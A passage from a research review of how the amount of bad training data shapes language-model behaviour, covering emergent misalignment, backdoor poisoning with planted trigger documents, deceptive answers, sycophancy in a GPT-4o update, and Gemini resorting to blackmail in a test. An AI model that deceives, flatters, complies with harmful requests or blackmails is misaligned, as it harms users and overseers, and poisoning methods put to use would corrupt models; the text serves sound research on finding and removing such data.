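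In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, using five different proportions of wrong answers. They then asked the models general questions and recorded how many of their replies were harmful.

| Share of wrong answers in training | Finance, obviously wrong | Finance, subtly wrong | Law, obviously wrong | Law, subtly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
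| 10, 25 or 50 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 75 percent | 9.5 percent | 5.0 percent | 2.3 percent | 0 percent |
| 90 percent | 22.5 percent | 38.9 percent | 29.7 percent | 46.5 percent |

Insecure code produced no harmful answers at any share of the training data. The paper's health results repeat its finance figures exactly, so they can't count as another case. The paper's tables don't support the claim in its discussion that 10 to 25 percent of wrong data already makes a model far more dangerous. Even on legal questions, models trained on obviously wrong legal advice gave 0, 1, 6, 37 and 87 dangerous answers out of 100 as the share of wrong data rose from 10 to 90 percent.

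Ouyang and colleagues' method may exaggerate the threshold. They used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer every time, so a model that would otherwise answer harmfully one time in five can score zero. This might be one reason Wang and colleagues saw misalignment at 25 percent bad data and Ouyang and colleagues saw none at 50 percent.

When 75 percent of the data was bad, subtle errors did less harm than obvious ones, but at 90 percent they did more, so neither kind is consistently more harmful. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B was most common after training on bad medical advice. It was much less common after training on reckless advice about extreme sports, the most explicitly harmful of the four datasets. That result comes from a single random seed. Paulo and colleagues found that even examples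 from one dataset can differ greatly in influence, so two datasets with the same share of bad advice may not have the same effect.

### Two curves from the same model

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that the same weights can produce both a gradual rise in harmful behavior and a sudden one past a threshold. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, with some of the correct answers replaced by subtly harmful ones. One test measured how often the model declined chances to gain resources or influence it didn't need, and another measured how often it gave harmful medical advice. Kaplan ran the tests with and without letting the model reason in writing before it answered.

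| Share of harmful answers in training | 25 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent | 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in declining, reasoning off (percentage points) | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Fall in declining, reasoning on (percentage points) | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning off | 8 percent | 25 percent | 42 percent | 51 percent | 54 percent |
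| Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | 0 percent | 0 percent | 2 percent | 4 percent | 7 percent |

With reasoning off, both behaviors grew steadily, though not quite linearly, with the share of harmful answers. With reasoning on, self-interested behavior hardly changed until the share reached 90 percent. Readings of the model's internal activity moved steadily with the share, as they had in GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, also changed gradually. Its refusal rate fell by 18.6 points at a share of 75 percent and by 30.6 points at 100 percent.

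The bottom of the gradual curve is uncertain. With reasoning off, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more, so the 4.7-point fall at a 25 percent share could be noise.

The wording of a prompt can affect misalignment as much as reasoning does. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned in every mixture with up to 90 percent insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an added instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which makes the prompt resemble the insecure code. With this instruction, 22.3 percent of the answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 20 percent of the data, and 25.0 percent when it made up 90 percent.

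The second set of results suggests that cutting the share of insecure code from 90 to 20 percent would remove only about a tenth of the misalignment on such prompts, though a developer who saw only the first set might conclude that the mixture was safe. GPT-4.1's misalignment rose more steeply, from 31.2 percent with 20 percent insecure code to 43.3 percent with 90 percent.

Averages can also hide that, for some questions, misalignment peaked at a middle share of bad data and then declined as that share rose. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the difference between peak and trough was too large to be chance.

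### Dishonesty at small shares

Some experiments have found effects when only a few percent of the data are bad. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary instruction data and tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. When the wrong advice made up 1 percent of the mixture, fine-tuning lowered the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B by 25 percent and that of Llama 3.1 8B by 8 percent.

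A second test measured deception, meaning that a model's final answer contradicted what it had concluded in its reasoning. Qwen's deception rate was 18.9 percent without bad data, and 22.8, 25.0, 26.1 and 26.3 percent when bad data made up 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent of the total. The rate seems to level off early. Llama's rate showed no clear trend. It was 25.7 percent without bad data, 21.1 percent at a share of 5 percent, 30.6 percent at a share of 30 percent and 26.7 percent at a share of 50 percent. Swings that large make it hard to trust the smooth rise in Qwen.

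*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports that dishonesty is substantial when 1 to 5 percent of samples are misaligned, and that lowering the share from 50 percent reduces it only marginally. If dishonesty levels off this early, a filter that misses a few percent of the bad documents may accomplish very little.

### Short, popular posts

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) is a closer test of mildly bad data than the work on wrong medical advice, which is recognizably bad. It used Twitter posts that few readers would think worth deleting. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on roughly 1.2 million tokens of posts and then repeated its instruction training. "Junk" posts were short and very popular, while the control posts were long and had received no likes or replies.

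| Share of junk posts | 0 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent | 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on difficult science questions, with written reasoning | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Risk score on harmful requests (higher is worse) | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |

As the share of junk data rose, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster. Willingness to help with harmful requests jumped somewhere between 20 and 50 percent junk and then stayed level. On these figures, a developer whose data was all junk could replace half of it without making the model safer.

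This is only weak evidence that masses of mildly bad data drive harmful behavior. Training on the control posts alone already raised the risk score from 61.4 to 68.0. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by one property at a time, length made far more difference than popularity. The risk score was 89.8 for short posts and 61.2 for long ones, compared with 71.2 for popular posts and 64.8 for unpopular ones. Training on short texts may simply have made the model less likely to refuse. When they instead defined junk using a language model's quality ratings, the score was between 83.8 and 89.8 at every share of junk, including zero. Xing and colleagues describe the effect of the junk share on safety as fluctuating.

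### Number or share

Wang and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues and Kaplan all kept their datasets at 6,000 examples, so the number of bad examples and their share rose together. The distinction matters when a dataset grows, because adding good examples weakens the effect of the bad ones if the behavior depends on their share, but not if it depends on their number.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001 percent of a model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 percent, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. Although 0.001 percent is a very small share, it would be about 12,600 documents in a collection the size of Dolma 3. This result covers only one amount of misinformation, so it shows that harmful behavior begins to rise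 at a very small share but not how it grows as the share increases.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of bad documents matters more than their share of the training text. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more text, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. At every model size, 100 documents were too few to teach the behavior but 250 were enough, even though those 250 made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016 percent of the largest one's.

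The behavior therefore depended on the number of planted documents, with a threshold somewhere between 100 and 250, and their share of the training data hardly mattered. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success rate. These results clearly fit the tail explanation, since removing 150 of the 250 planted documents would presumably have prevented the behavior. But Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviors, and they leave open whether more complex ones need more documents.

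By contrast, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) found that the strength of a planted general preference depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned documents. Screening the content did not remove the effect.

Broad misalignment also seems to depend more on the share of bad examples in the training data than on their number, at least once there are enough of them. Paulo and colleagues trained only on bad advice and got about as much misalignment from a random 5 percent of it as from all of it. In Rosser and Lee's experiment with financial advice, half the examples were bad. Deleting half of all the examples at random kept that share the same, and the misalignment rate fell by only about a quarter. Some of that drop may have come from the shorter training.

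### Why a rare trigger may depend on number

One hypothesis is that good documents counteract bad ones only when both concern the same kind of prompt. For example, a strange trigger phrase may appear only in 250 planted documents, where gibberish always follows it. A billion other documents would then contain no counterexample, and the model would need only enough repetitions to learn the pattern. The number of planted documents would therefore matter more than their share of the data.

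Contempt for beginners could appear in reply to any beginner's question, so every patient answer in the data is a counterexample. The model's tone would therefore depend on the share of these answers that are contemptuous.

The results for GPT-4o fit this hypothesis. Ordinary conversations almost eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions but had little effect when prompts resembled code. If the hypothesis is right, adding good documents protects a model only in the situations those documents cover.

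Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, propose a mathematical model that makes part of this idea precise, although they developed it to explain a stranger result, that adding clean examples can make a trait appear more often. They studied whether Qwen3-8B learned to answer in German when a prompt contained a certain name. In training sets of 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was zero with no poisoned examples, 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the examples were poisoned, and zero again when all of them were. Adding 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones raised the rate from zero to 72.0 percent.

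Their explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples cannot tell whether the trait belongs to the name or to the task, because the two always occur together. Clean examples of the same task without the name resolve the ambiguity. In their model, the strength of the triggered behavior is

**L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))**

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, with a much smaller than c.

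When similar clean data are plentiful, the last term almost disappears and L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. For instance, if a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3 percent. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 76 percent, and adding more cannot raise it above 77 percent. Souly's pretrained models, which saw enormous amounts of clean text, may have been close to this limit.

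The formula does not explain some results. Gemma 3 4B learned the behavior without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples, though the formula predicts it never would. When there were very few poisoned examples, adding clean data also weakened the behavior again once training batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example.

Clarke and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in harmful behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at simple tasks, under a prompt that asked it only to pass the grading script. When all of the training examples showed cheating, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under that prompt. When 20 percent showed cheating and the rest were honest answers under an ordinary prompt, 15.7 percent of its answers were misaligned under the grading-script prompt. Replacing most of the bad examples with good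 ones made the model worse under that prompt and hardly changed its behavior under the ordinary one.

### Which behaviors follow which curve

| Behavior | Curve | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment on ordinary questions | Threshold, at shares from 25 percent to above 90 percent | Wang and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues; Dubiński and colleagues |
| Self-interest and harmful medical advice, with reasoning off | Gradual, close to linear | Kaplan |
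| GPT-4o's misalignment on prompts that resemble the bad data | Nearly saturated at a share of 20 percent | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Dishonesty | Perhaps saturated at a few percent, with much noise | Hu and colleagues |
| Help with harmful requests after training on short, popular posts | A jump between 20 and 50 percent, then level | Xing and colleagues |
| Gibberish after a rare trigger | Threshold between 100 and 250 documents | Souly and colleagues |
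| Triggered behavior with similar clean data | Rises, then falls | Clarke and colleagues |

The tail explanation is strongest for rare triggers. The high thresholds are evidence against it for broad misalignment on ordinary questions, because wrong advice that has no visible effect at 25 or 50 percent of the data is unlikely to do much at 1 percent. More extreme documents could still have an effect at 1 percent, and these curves can't rule that out, because each comes from mixing one kind of bad data with good data.

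None of these experiments varied extreme and mildly bad documents separately within the same dataset, so none directly compares the two explanations. Nor did any vary the number and share of bad documents independently for both a triggered behavior and a general one in the same model. For broad misalignment, there are few measurements at shares below 5 percent, and the tests may be too coarse to detect a small effect there. None of the studies measured how an everyday fault, such as contempt for beginners, grows with the amount of bad data, which in that case might be slightly dismissive manuals and forum replies.

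## When does removing a small part of the fine-tuning data remove the behavior?

Removing a small part of the data can remove the behavior only if the rest would not cause it alone. In the experiments with bad advice, the rest did cause it, but most real fine-tuning data are unrelated to any particular fault. Goodfire's study of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, used such data. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, who ran it, planted nothing in the data and traced a fault that Ai2's own preference training had introduced.

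### Harmful requests with a word limit

After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 generally refused harmful requests. After preference training, it still refused them unless they included a formatting instruction. For example, both versions refused in all 100 attempts when asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When Xiao and Aranguri added "(no more than 50 words)" to the request, the supervised fine-tuned version still refused every time, but the preference-trained version complied in 95 of 100 attempts. They found the same pattern across 120 such prompts from real chatbot conversations, and it was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

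To find the preference pairs responsible, the researchers built an activation probe. They had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that the earlier version refused but the later version answered harmfully, and only when a formatting instruction was attached. They ran both versions' answers through the earlier version and recorded its average internal activity on each. For each request, they subtracted the activity for the refusal from the activity for the harmful answer to get a direction, then averaged the 150 directions to make the probe. When they pushed the earlier version's activity in the probe's direction, it began to comply with harmful requests, again only when a formatting instruction was present.

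They then did the same subtraction for every preference pair, taking the activity for the rejected response from the activity for the accepted one. A pair ranks high if the result points in nearly the same direction as the probe, which suggests that training on the pair moves the model toward the harmful behavior. The top-ranked pairs, which rewarded complying over refusing, often included detailed instructions about tone and format.

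Xiao and Aranguri deleted the top-ranked pairs from the dataset of 378,000 and repeated the preference training. Deleting 30,000 pairs, about 8 percent, reduced harmful answers to the 120 prompts by 63 percent. This reduction is measured against a model retrained on all the pairs, so it includes any effect that deleting pairs at random would have. As a control, they also ran random deletions of the same sizes. If the pairs' influences are additive, deleting a random 8 percent should reduce the behavior by only about 8 percent.

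Xiao and Aranguri also tried two other ways of ranking pairs for deletion. One used the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings for the two responses in each pair, and the other compared gradients. Both reduced the behavior more than the probe did at the smallest deletion, a few thousand pairs, but less when tens of thousands were deleted. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with an existing probe, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for GPT-5-mini.

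The deletion hardly affected the model's scores for mathematics and following instructions, though it made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

### Swapping labels and dropping sources

Xiao and Aranguri also kept the 30,000 pairs but swapped their labels, so that the model learned to prefer the response it had previously learned to avoid. Harmful answers fell by 78 percent, and the mathematics score dropped slightly. Swapping removes the original pairs and adds reversed ones, so the additional 15 percentage points over removal alone measure the benefit of the reversed pairs, not the harm from the original ones.

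Deleting the pairs removed 63 percent of the behavior, but swapping them still left more than a fifth of it. If influences simply added, swapping would have about twice the effect of deletion, because it removes each pair's influence and adds an equal one in the opposite direction, so it should have removed all of the behavior. Perhaps other pairs cause the remaining harmful answers, or reversed pairs have less effect as such answers become rare.

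How Ai2 built the dataset may explain why so many pairs rewarded compliance. Several language models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded their answers. The highest-graded answer became the accepted response, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected one. If GPT-4o gave credit for following instructions, a harmful answer of exactly the requested length could easily beat a refusal. Ranking the pairs shows which ones are worst, but the grading may explain why there are so many, which is Rose's distinction between the causes of cases and the causes of incidence.

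Xiao and Aranguri achieved their largest reduction in harmful answers, 84 percent, by removing whole sources of data. They identified the four models, out of 20, whose accepted responses appeared most often in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, and deleted every pair in which either response came from one of those four. Mathematics performance did not change significantly. They tried four ways of ranking the pairs, each of which identified a different set of four models, and the 84 percent is for the most effective set.

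Four of the 20 models are a fifth of the sources, but they can account for much more than a fifth of the pairs because each pair contains responses from two models. If all 20 contributed equally, the chance that neither response came from the four would be 16/20 × 15/19, or 63 percent, so the deletion would remove about 37 percent of the pairs.

| Change to the preference data | Share of pairs affected | Fall in harmful answers | Fall divided by share |
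|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 8 percent | 63 percent | 7.9 |
| Swap the labels on the same pairs | 8 percent | 78 percent | 9.8 |
| Delete every pair involving the four worst models | About 37 percent, if all models contributed equally | 84 percent | 2.3 |

Removing the sources eliminated more of the behavior, but probably much less efficiently, since most of the deleted pairs presumably had nothing to do with harmful requests. Losing those pairs may not matter to a developer with plenty of data.

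### Whether 8 percent is a tail

The top 8 percent of the pairs had about eight times the effect expected from their number alone, which supports the tail explanation. But that 8 percent is 30,000 pairs, too many to count as a few extreme documents. Reading them at one a minute for eight hours a day would take about two months.

By contrast, when Paulo and colleagues deleted the most influential fifth of their bad career advice, misaligned answers fell by only about a ninth. The results probably differ because all of the remaining career advice was bad, whereas most of the remaining preference pairs were about other subjects, and some taught the model to refuse.

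The behavior in OLMo 2 was also narrow, since it appeared only when a harmful request came with a formatting instruction. Relatively few documents in a general dataset are likely to affect how a model responds to such prompts.

### The same fault in a newer dataset

Models other than OLMo 2 also lost refusals. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined Dolci, the preference dataset for Olmo 3, which has about 260,000 pairs. They found that preference training made four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes some of the pairs responsible. In one, the user asks the model to find a drug dealer in a fictional world without ethics. The accepted response plays along, and the rejected one refuses. According to Ai2 (2026), such pairs account for part of the change.

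Bhalla and colleagues compared filtering with reward shaping, which keeps the data but changes the rewards. Preference training in effect gives each response a reward r, and reward shaping replaces it with r − λs, where s measures how strongly the response shows an unwanted trait and λ sets the size of the penalty. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can stop a model from learning a behavior, but reward shaping with a large enough λ can teach it the opposite. Swapping labels probably has an advantage over deletion for the same reason.

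They also tested how well removal works when a trait is spread thinly through the text. They rewrote the responses to 5 percent of the fine-tuning prompts to show a trait such as cheerfulness, formality or a habit of mentioning goblins, and created preference pairs that favored the trait for 5 percent of the preference prompts. The model trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of benchmark questions, so a small share of the data can have a large effect when all of it shows the same trait.

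Bhalla and colleagues tried to undo the training by removing individual words or word pieces that showed the trait, leaving the rest of each document in place. This worked less well than other methods for broad traits such as cheerfulness. Mentions of goblins are easy to locate, but a cheerful tone can run through a whole response without any one word being especially cheerful. The trait is then spread across many mild words in a document, just as it can be spread across many mild documents in a dataset. Deleting whole rewritten documents would have avoided this problem, but only because the experimenters knew which ones had been rewritten.

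### Mixtures that are half bad

Filtering also works on datasets that contain far more bad examples. In *Concept Influence*, Matthew Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each of four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained either biased or conspiratorial opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or wrong solutions to school math problems. A language model graded the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for how "evil" they were. For all four datasets, removing the most influential examples and retraining substantially lowered the score.

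Kowal and colleagues also found that training on only the most influential 10 to 20 percent of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 with the full dataset and about 10 with the selected examples. They conclude that a small fraction of the data can dominate misalignment.

The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the selection also changed the share of bad examples. A good ranking puts the bad examples first, so the top 10 or 20 percent would be almost entirely bad, compared with half of the full dataset. For emergent misalignment, the share of bad examples often matters more than their number, so a random selection from the bad half might also produce a worse model than the full mixture. Showing that the top examples are unusually strong would require comparing them with an equal number of randomly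 chosen bad ones. Paulo and colleagues made this comparison using only bad data and found real but gradual differences.

Kowal and colleagues also grouped the examples of biased opinions by the concepts they contained and removed whole groups. The most influential 20 percent of the concepts covered about 70 percent of the training examples. As with the four source models, whether a part of the data is small depends on what is counted.

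Their other test used OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees that volunteers wrote for training assistants. About 2 to 3 percent of it is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The researchers then trained on only the 5 percent of the data that a simple probe rated safest. The resulting model followed instructions just as well, and its evil score was 0.8.

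Training on only the safest 5 percent of the data thus prevented about 83 percent of the increase in the evil score. The remaining 17 percent is more than three times what 5 percent of the data would produce if all the data contributed equally. This filtering is useful in practice because the model loses no measured ability, but it is weak evidence for the tail explanation. The whole increase was less than 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the score rose with the amount of training data, so some of the benefit may come from training on less. Deleting only the toxic 2 or 3 percent would test the explanation more directly.

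### Sycophancy and the preference data

Sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, was harder to trace to a part of the data. Training on Dolci had little effect on sycophancy in general, though Bhalla and colleagues had expected it to increase. They found a small group of pairs that taught the model to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. Their best intervention reduced this praise on average, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

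General sycophancy was already high before preference training, so filtering the preference data could have done little to reduce it. The researchers found few clearly sycophantic pairs outside the physics group. When they penalized sycophancy, it returned roughly to its level before preference training. A heavier penalty reduced the model's general abilities without making it less sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

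On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem.

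This resembles the mild-mass explanation. A thumbs-up for a pleasant answer is an ordinary piece of data, and no reader would delete it as harmful. But training can turn a slight average preference into a strong habit. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning that Bhalla and colleagues describe, a difference d in reward between two kinds of answer changes their relative odds as follows:

**new odds = old odds × exp(d/β)**

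Here β determines how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous behavior. Suppose the reward is the share of users who give a thumbs-up, and that 82 percent approve of agreeable answers and 78 percent of candid ones, so d is 0.04. If β is 0.02 and the model originally gave the two kinds equally often, 88 percent of its answers will be agreeable after training.

Removing the worst ratings would barely help. Suppose half of the ratings are for agreeable answers, and the developer deletes 1 percent of all ratings, every one a thumbs-up for an extremely flattering answer. Approval of agreeable answers falls from 82 to 81.6 percent, and the model still gives them 86 percent of the time. Halving the weight of the whole feedback reward lowers the figure to 73 percent. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones.)

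OpenAI also believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In the example, a main reward that favored candid answers by 0.04 would exactly cancel the effect of the ratings. If other changes then halved the main reward's influence, 73 percent of answers would become agreeable even if the ratings stayed the same. The users' slight preference and the weakened main reward would then cause the problem together, and fixing either could prevent it.

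OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It also mentioned changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. It did not report retraining the model without some of the ratings, or how the preference for agreeable answers was distributed among users. If a small group of enthusiastic users accounted for most of that preference, the ratings would have an extreme tail.

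Even if the cause was diffuse, with millions of ratings each contributing a little, the ratings all reached the model through one new reward, which OpenAI could have removed or given less weight. Finding the problem beforehand was harder, because OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The users who tried the update in a limited trial also seemed to like it, perhaps for the same reason that they rated agreeable answers highly. Some expert testers did think the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Restoring the old version undid all the changes at once, so the model's recovery can't show how much the ratings contributed.

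## Why does a behavior often survive the removal of its obvious sources?

Deleting 8 percent of the preference pairs eliminated most of OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests. Rosser and Lee tried the same kind of deletion on seven behaviors of the newer Olmo 3, and it worked for only one.

### Seven habits of Olmo 3

The habits appeared or became more common during Olmo 3 7B's supervised fine-tuning. The model used bold type and other formatting, presented both sides of a question, cited ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaned liberal on politics, gave answers friendly to the Chinese government, told distressed users that their feelings were valid, and refused harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere. Most of these habits are harmless, but a developer who wanted to remove a harmful one would use the same method.

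Rosser and Lee trained a small add-on to the midtrained model on a 1 percent sample of the data, about 25,000 examples, because repeating Ai2's full fine-tuning after every deletion would have cost too much. They scored every example for its likely contribution to each habit, using four kinds of method: EK-FAC influence scores, a probe of the model's internal activity, a measure of whether fine-tuning changed that activity in the same way on the example as on the test questions, and ratings by a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. They deleted the highest-scoring 10 percent, retrained, and compared the result with a model trained after deleting a random 10 percent. In a further round they deleted 25 percent.

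Targeted deletion clearly reduced refusal. For the other six habits, it generally did no better than random deletion, regardless of the scoring method. Deletion based on the probe's scores did seem to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had hardly become an assistant, and it scored like the midtrained model on every other habit too.

Deletion failed most strikingly for the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2 percent) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", so a deletion of 2,500 examples could have included them all. Yet the retrained models told users that their feelings were valid as often as before.

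Rosser and Lee also trained the add-on on coding problems alone, and on science and reasoning problems alone. The resulting models still leaned liberal and presented both sides. Bold type and the validation of feelings appeared less strongly, and refusal did not increase. Refusal came back when the researchers combined the coding problems with the quarter of the full dataset that scored highest for refusal. Refusal therefore comes from a particular part of the data, whereas almost any part seems to be enough to produce the liberal lean. The sources of that lean are extremely redundant, since even the coding problems produce it and they presumably contain very little politics.

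For bold type, the researchers edited the documents instead of deleting them. They removed the double asterisks that mark bold text and retrained the model, but it used bold type in as many of its answers as before.

### Whether the scoring was at fault

The four methods may have failed to find the responsible examples. Rosser and Lee checked the methods on their mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, where the sources of the misalignment are known. Each method chose 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to delete.

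| Method of choosing deletions | Examples of risky advice left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 | 18.72 percent |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.94 percent |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15 percent |
| Shift in internal activity | 1,942 | 6.14 percent |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65 percent |
| Language model's ratings | 163 | 0 percent |

The language model's ratings worked perfectly in this test, and the probe nearly did. But the test was easy, because the data came from two sources that any reader could tell apart, and only one of them caused the misalignment. It shows that ratings can find the responsible documents when those documents resemble the behavior. Influence scores are supposed to find documents that don't resemble it, but the EK-FAC scores barely beat random deletion even on this easy test. In the main experiment, all four methods could therefore have missed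 a set of harmless-looking examples with a large effect.

The models trained only on code are better evidence that no such set exists for most of the habits, because that experiment doesn't depend on a ranking. If a few hidden examples had taught the model to present both sides, a model trained only on coding problems should have lacked the habit, unless some of those examples were coding problems.

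The result for bold type is less certain. A reader who tried a quick replication with Claude's help reported that removing bold from the right data did reduce the model's use of it. The reader thought Rosser and Lee had changed only the coding data, although their description refers to the training data in general. In the reader's test, the midtrained model used bold in 69 percent of its answers before any fine-tuning, compared with 29 percent in the original study. If 69 percent is closer to the truth, much less of the habit is left for the fine-tuning data to explain. The reader used different questions and warned that the replication might contain errors.

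Olmo's midtraining data already include material much like the fine-tuning data, so deleting an example from fine-tuning may leave near copies in midtraining. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated the deletions for two habits, starting from a copy of the model saved before midtraining. Filtering worked somewhat better from this starting point, especially for the habit of validating feelings, and training on a single subject reproduced the habits less fully. Midtraining therefore seems to have supplied part of the behavior that the filters could not remove.

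By the researchers' standard, the model from the small training run gave a usable assistant's answer only 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Ai2's published model and 14.5 percent for the midtrained one. Models that scored lower as assistants often showed less of the habits too, so deleting data could appear to weaken a habit merely by making the model a worse assistant. Full fine-tuning on 100 times as much data might also teach habits that a small add-on only brings out. The study also does not address the filtering of pretraining text, as one of the researchers agreed when a reader called its title too broad.

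### Replacing responses instead of dropping them

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had the same problem with Gemini. The team had earlier traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, yet filtering suspected sources of a fault out of the fine-tuning data often did little to fix it.

Google DeepMind studied three faults in Gemini. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. It doubted that the year was 2026 when asked to summarize documents from that year. It also sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test where it acted as an agent and had the opportunity.

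The team listed seven possible reasons why a fault might survive filtering:

- The filter misses very mild examples.
- The responses carry the trait in a form unrelated to their content.
- Gemini learned a persona with the trait in pretraining, and fine-tuning leads it to identify with that persona.
- The model infers such a persona from the responses that remain.
- The prompts leave the behavior open, so the model falls back on its pretraining.
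- Some prompts have odd effects whatever the responses to them.
- Pretraining has fixed the trait so firmly that any fine-tuning data would produce it.

To narrow the list, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on four sets of responses to the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data. One set was Olmo's own, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

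The model trained on Gemini's responses doubted the date and committed blackmail, whereas the model trained on Olmo's data largely did not. Since the prompts were identical, the responses must have caused the difference. Pretraining therefore cannot have made these two faults immune to fine-tuning. Distress, by contrast, declined when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher (the model that writes the responses) had little effect on it.

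The researchers next mixed the two sets, choosing at random for each prompt whether to use Gemini's response or Olmo's. Confusion about the date rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the responses. Blackmail rose faster, so a smaller share was enough to produce it, though the results were noisier.

They then varied the responses to small groups of prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two responses mentioned a date. The model became confused about dates when they used Gemini's responses for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest, but not when they swapped the two. Yet when they dropped the 734 prompts and trained on Gemini's responses to the others, the confusion hardly changed. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

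A simple averaging model reproduces this result. Suppose that every response by Gemini pushes the model toward doubting the date, with a strength of 1, and that Olmo's responses have a strength of 0. The trait's final strength is the average over all the responses, but the 734 prompts count 50 times as much as the others because they resemble the test. (The 50 is invented.)

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 | Strength of the trait |
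|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | 1 |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | 0.20 |
| Dropped | Gemini's | 1 |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | 0.80 |
| Dropped | Olmo's | 0 |

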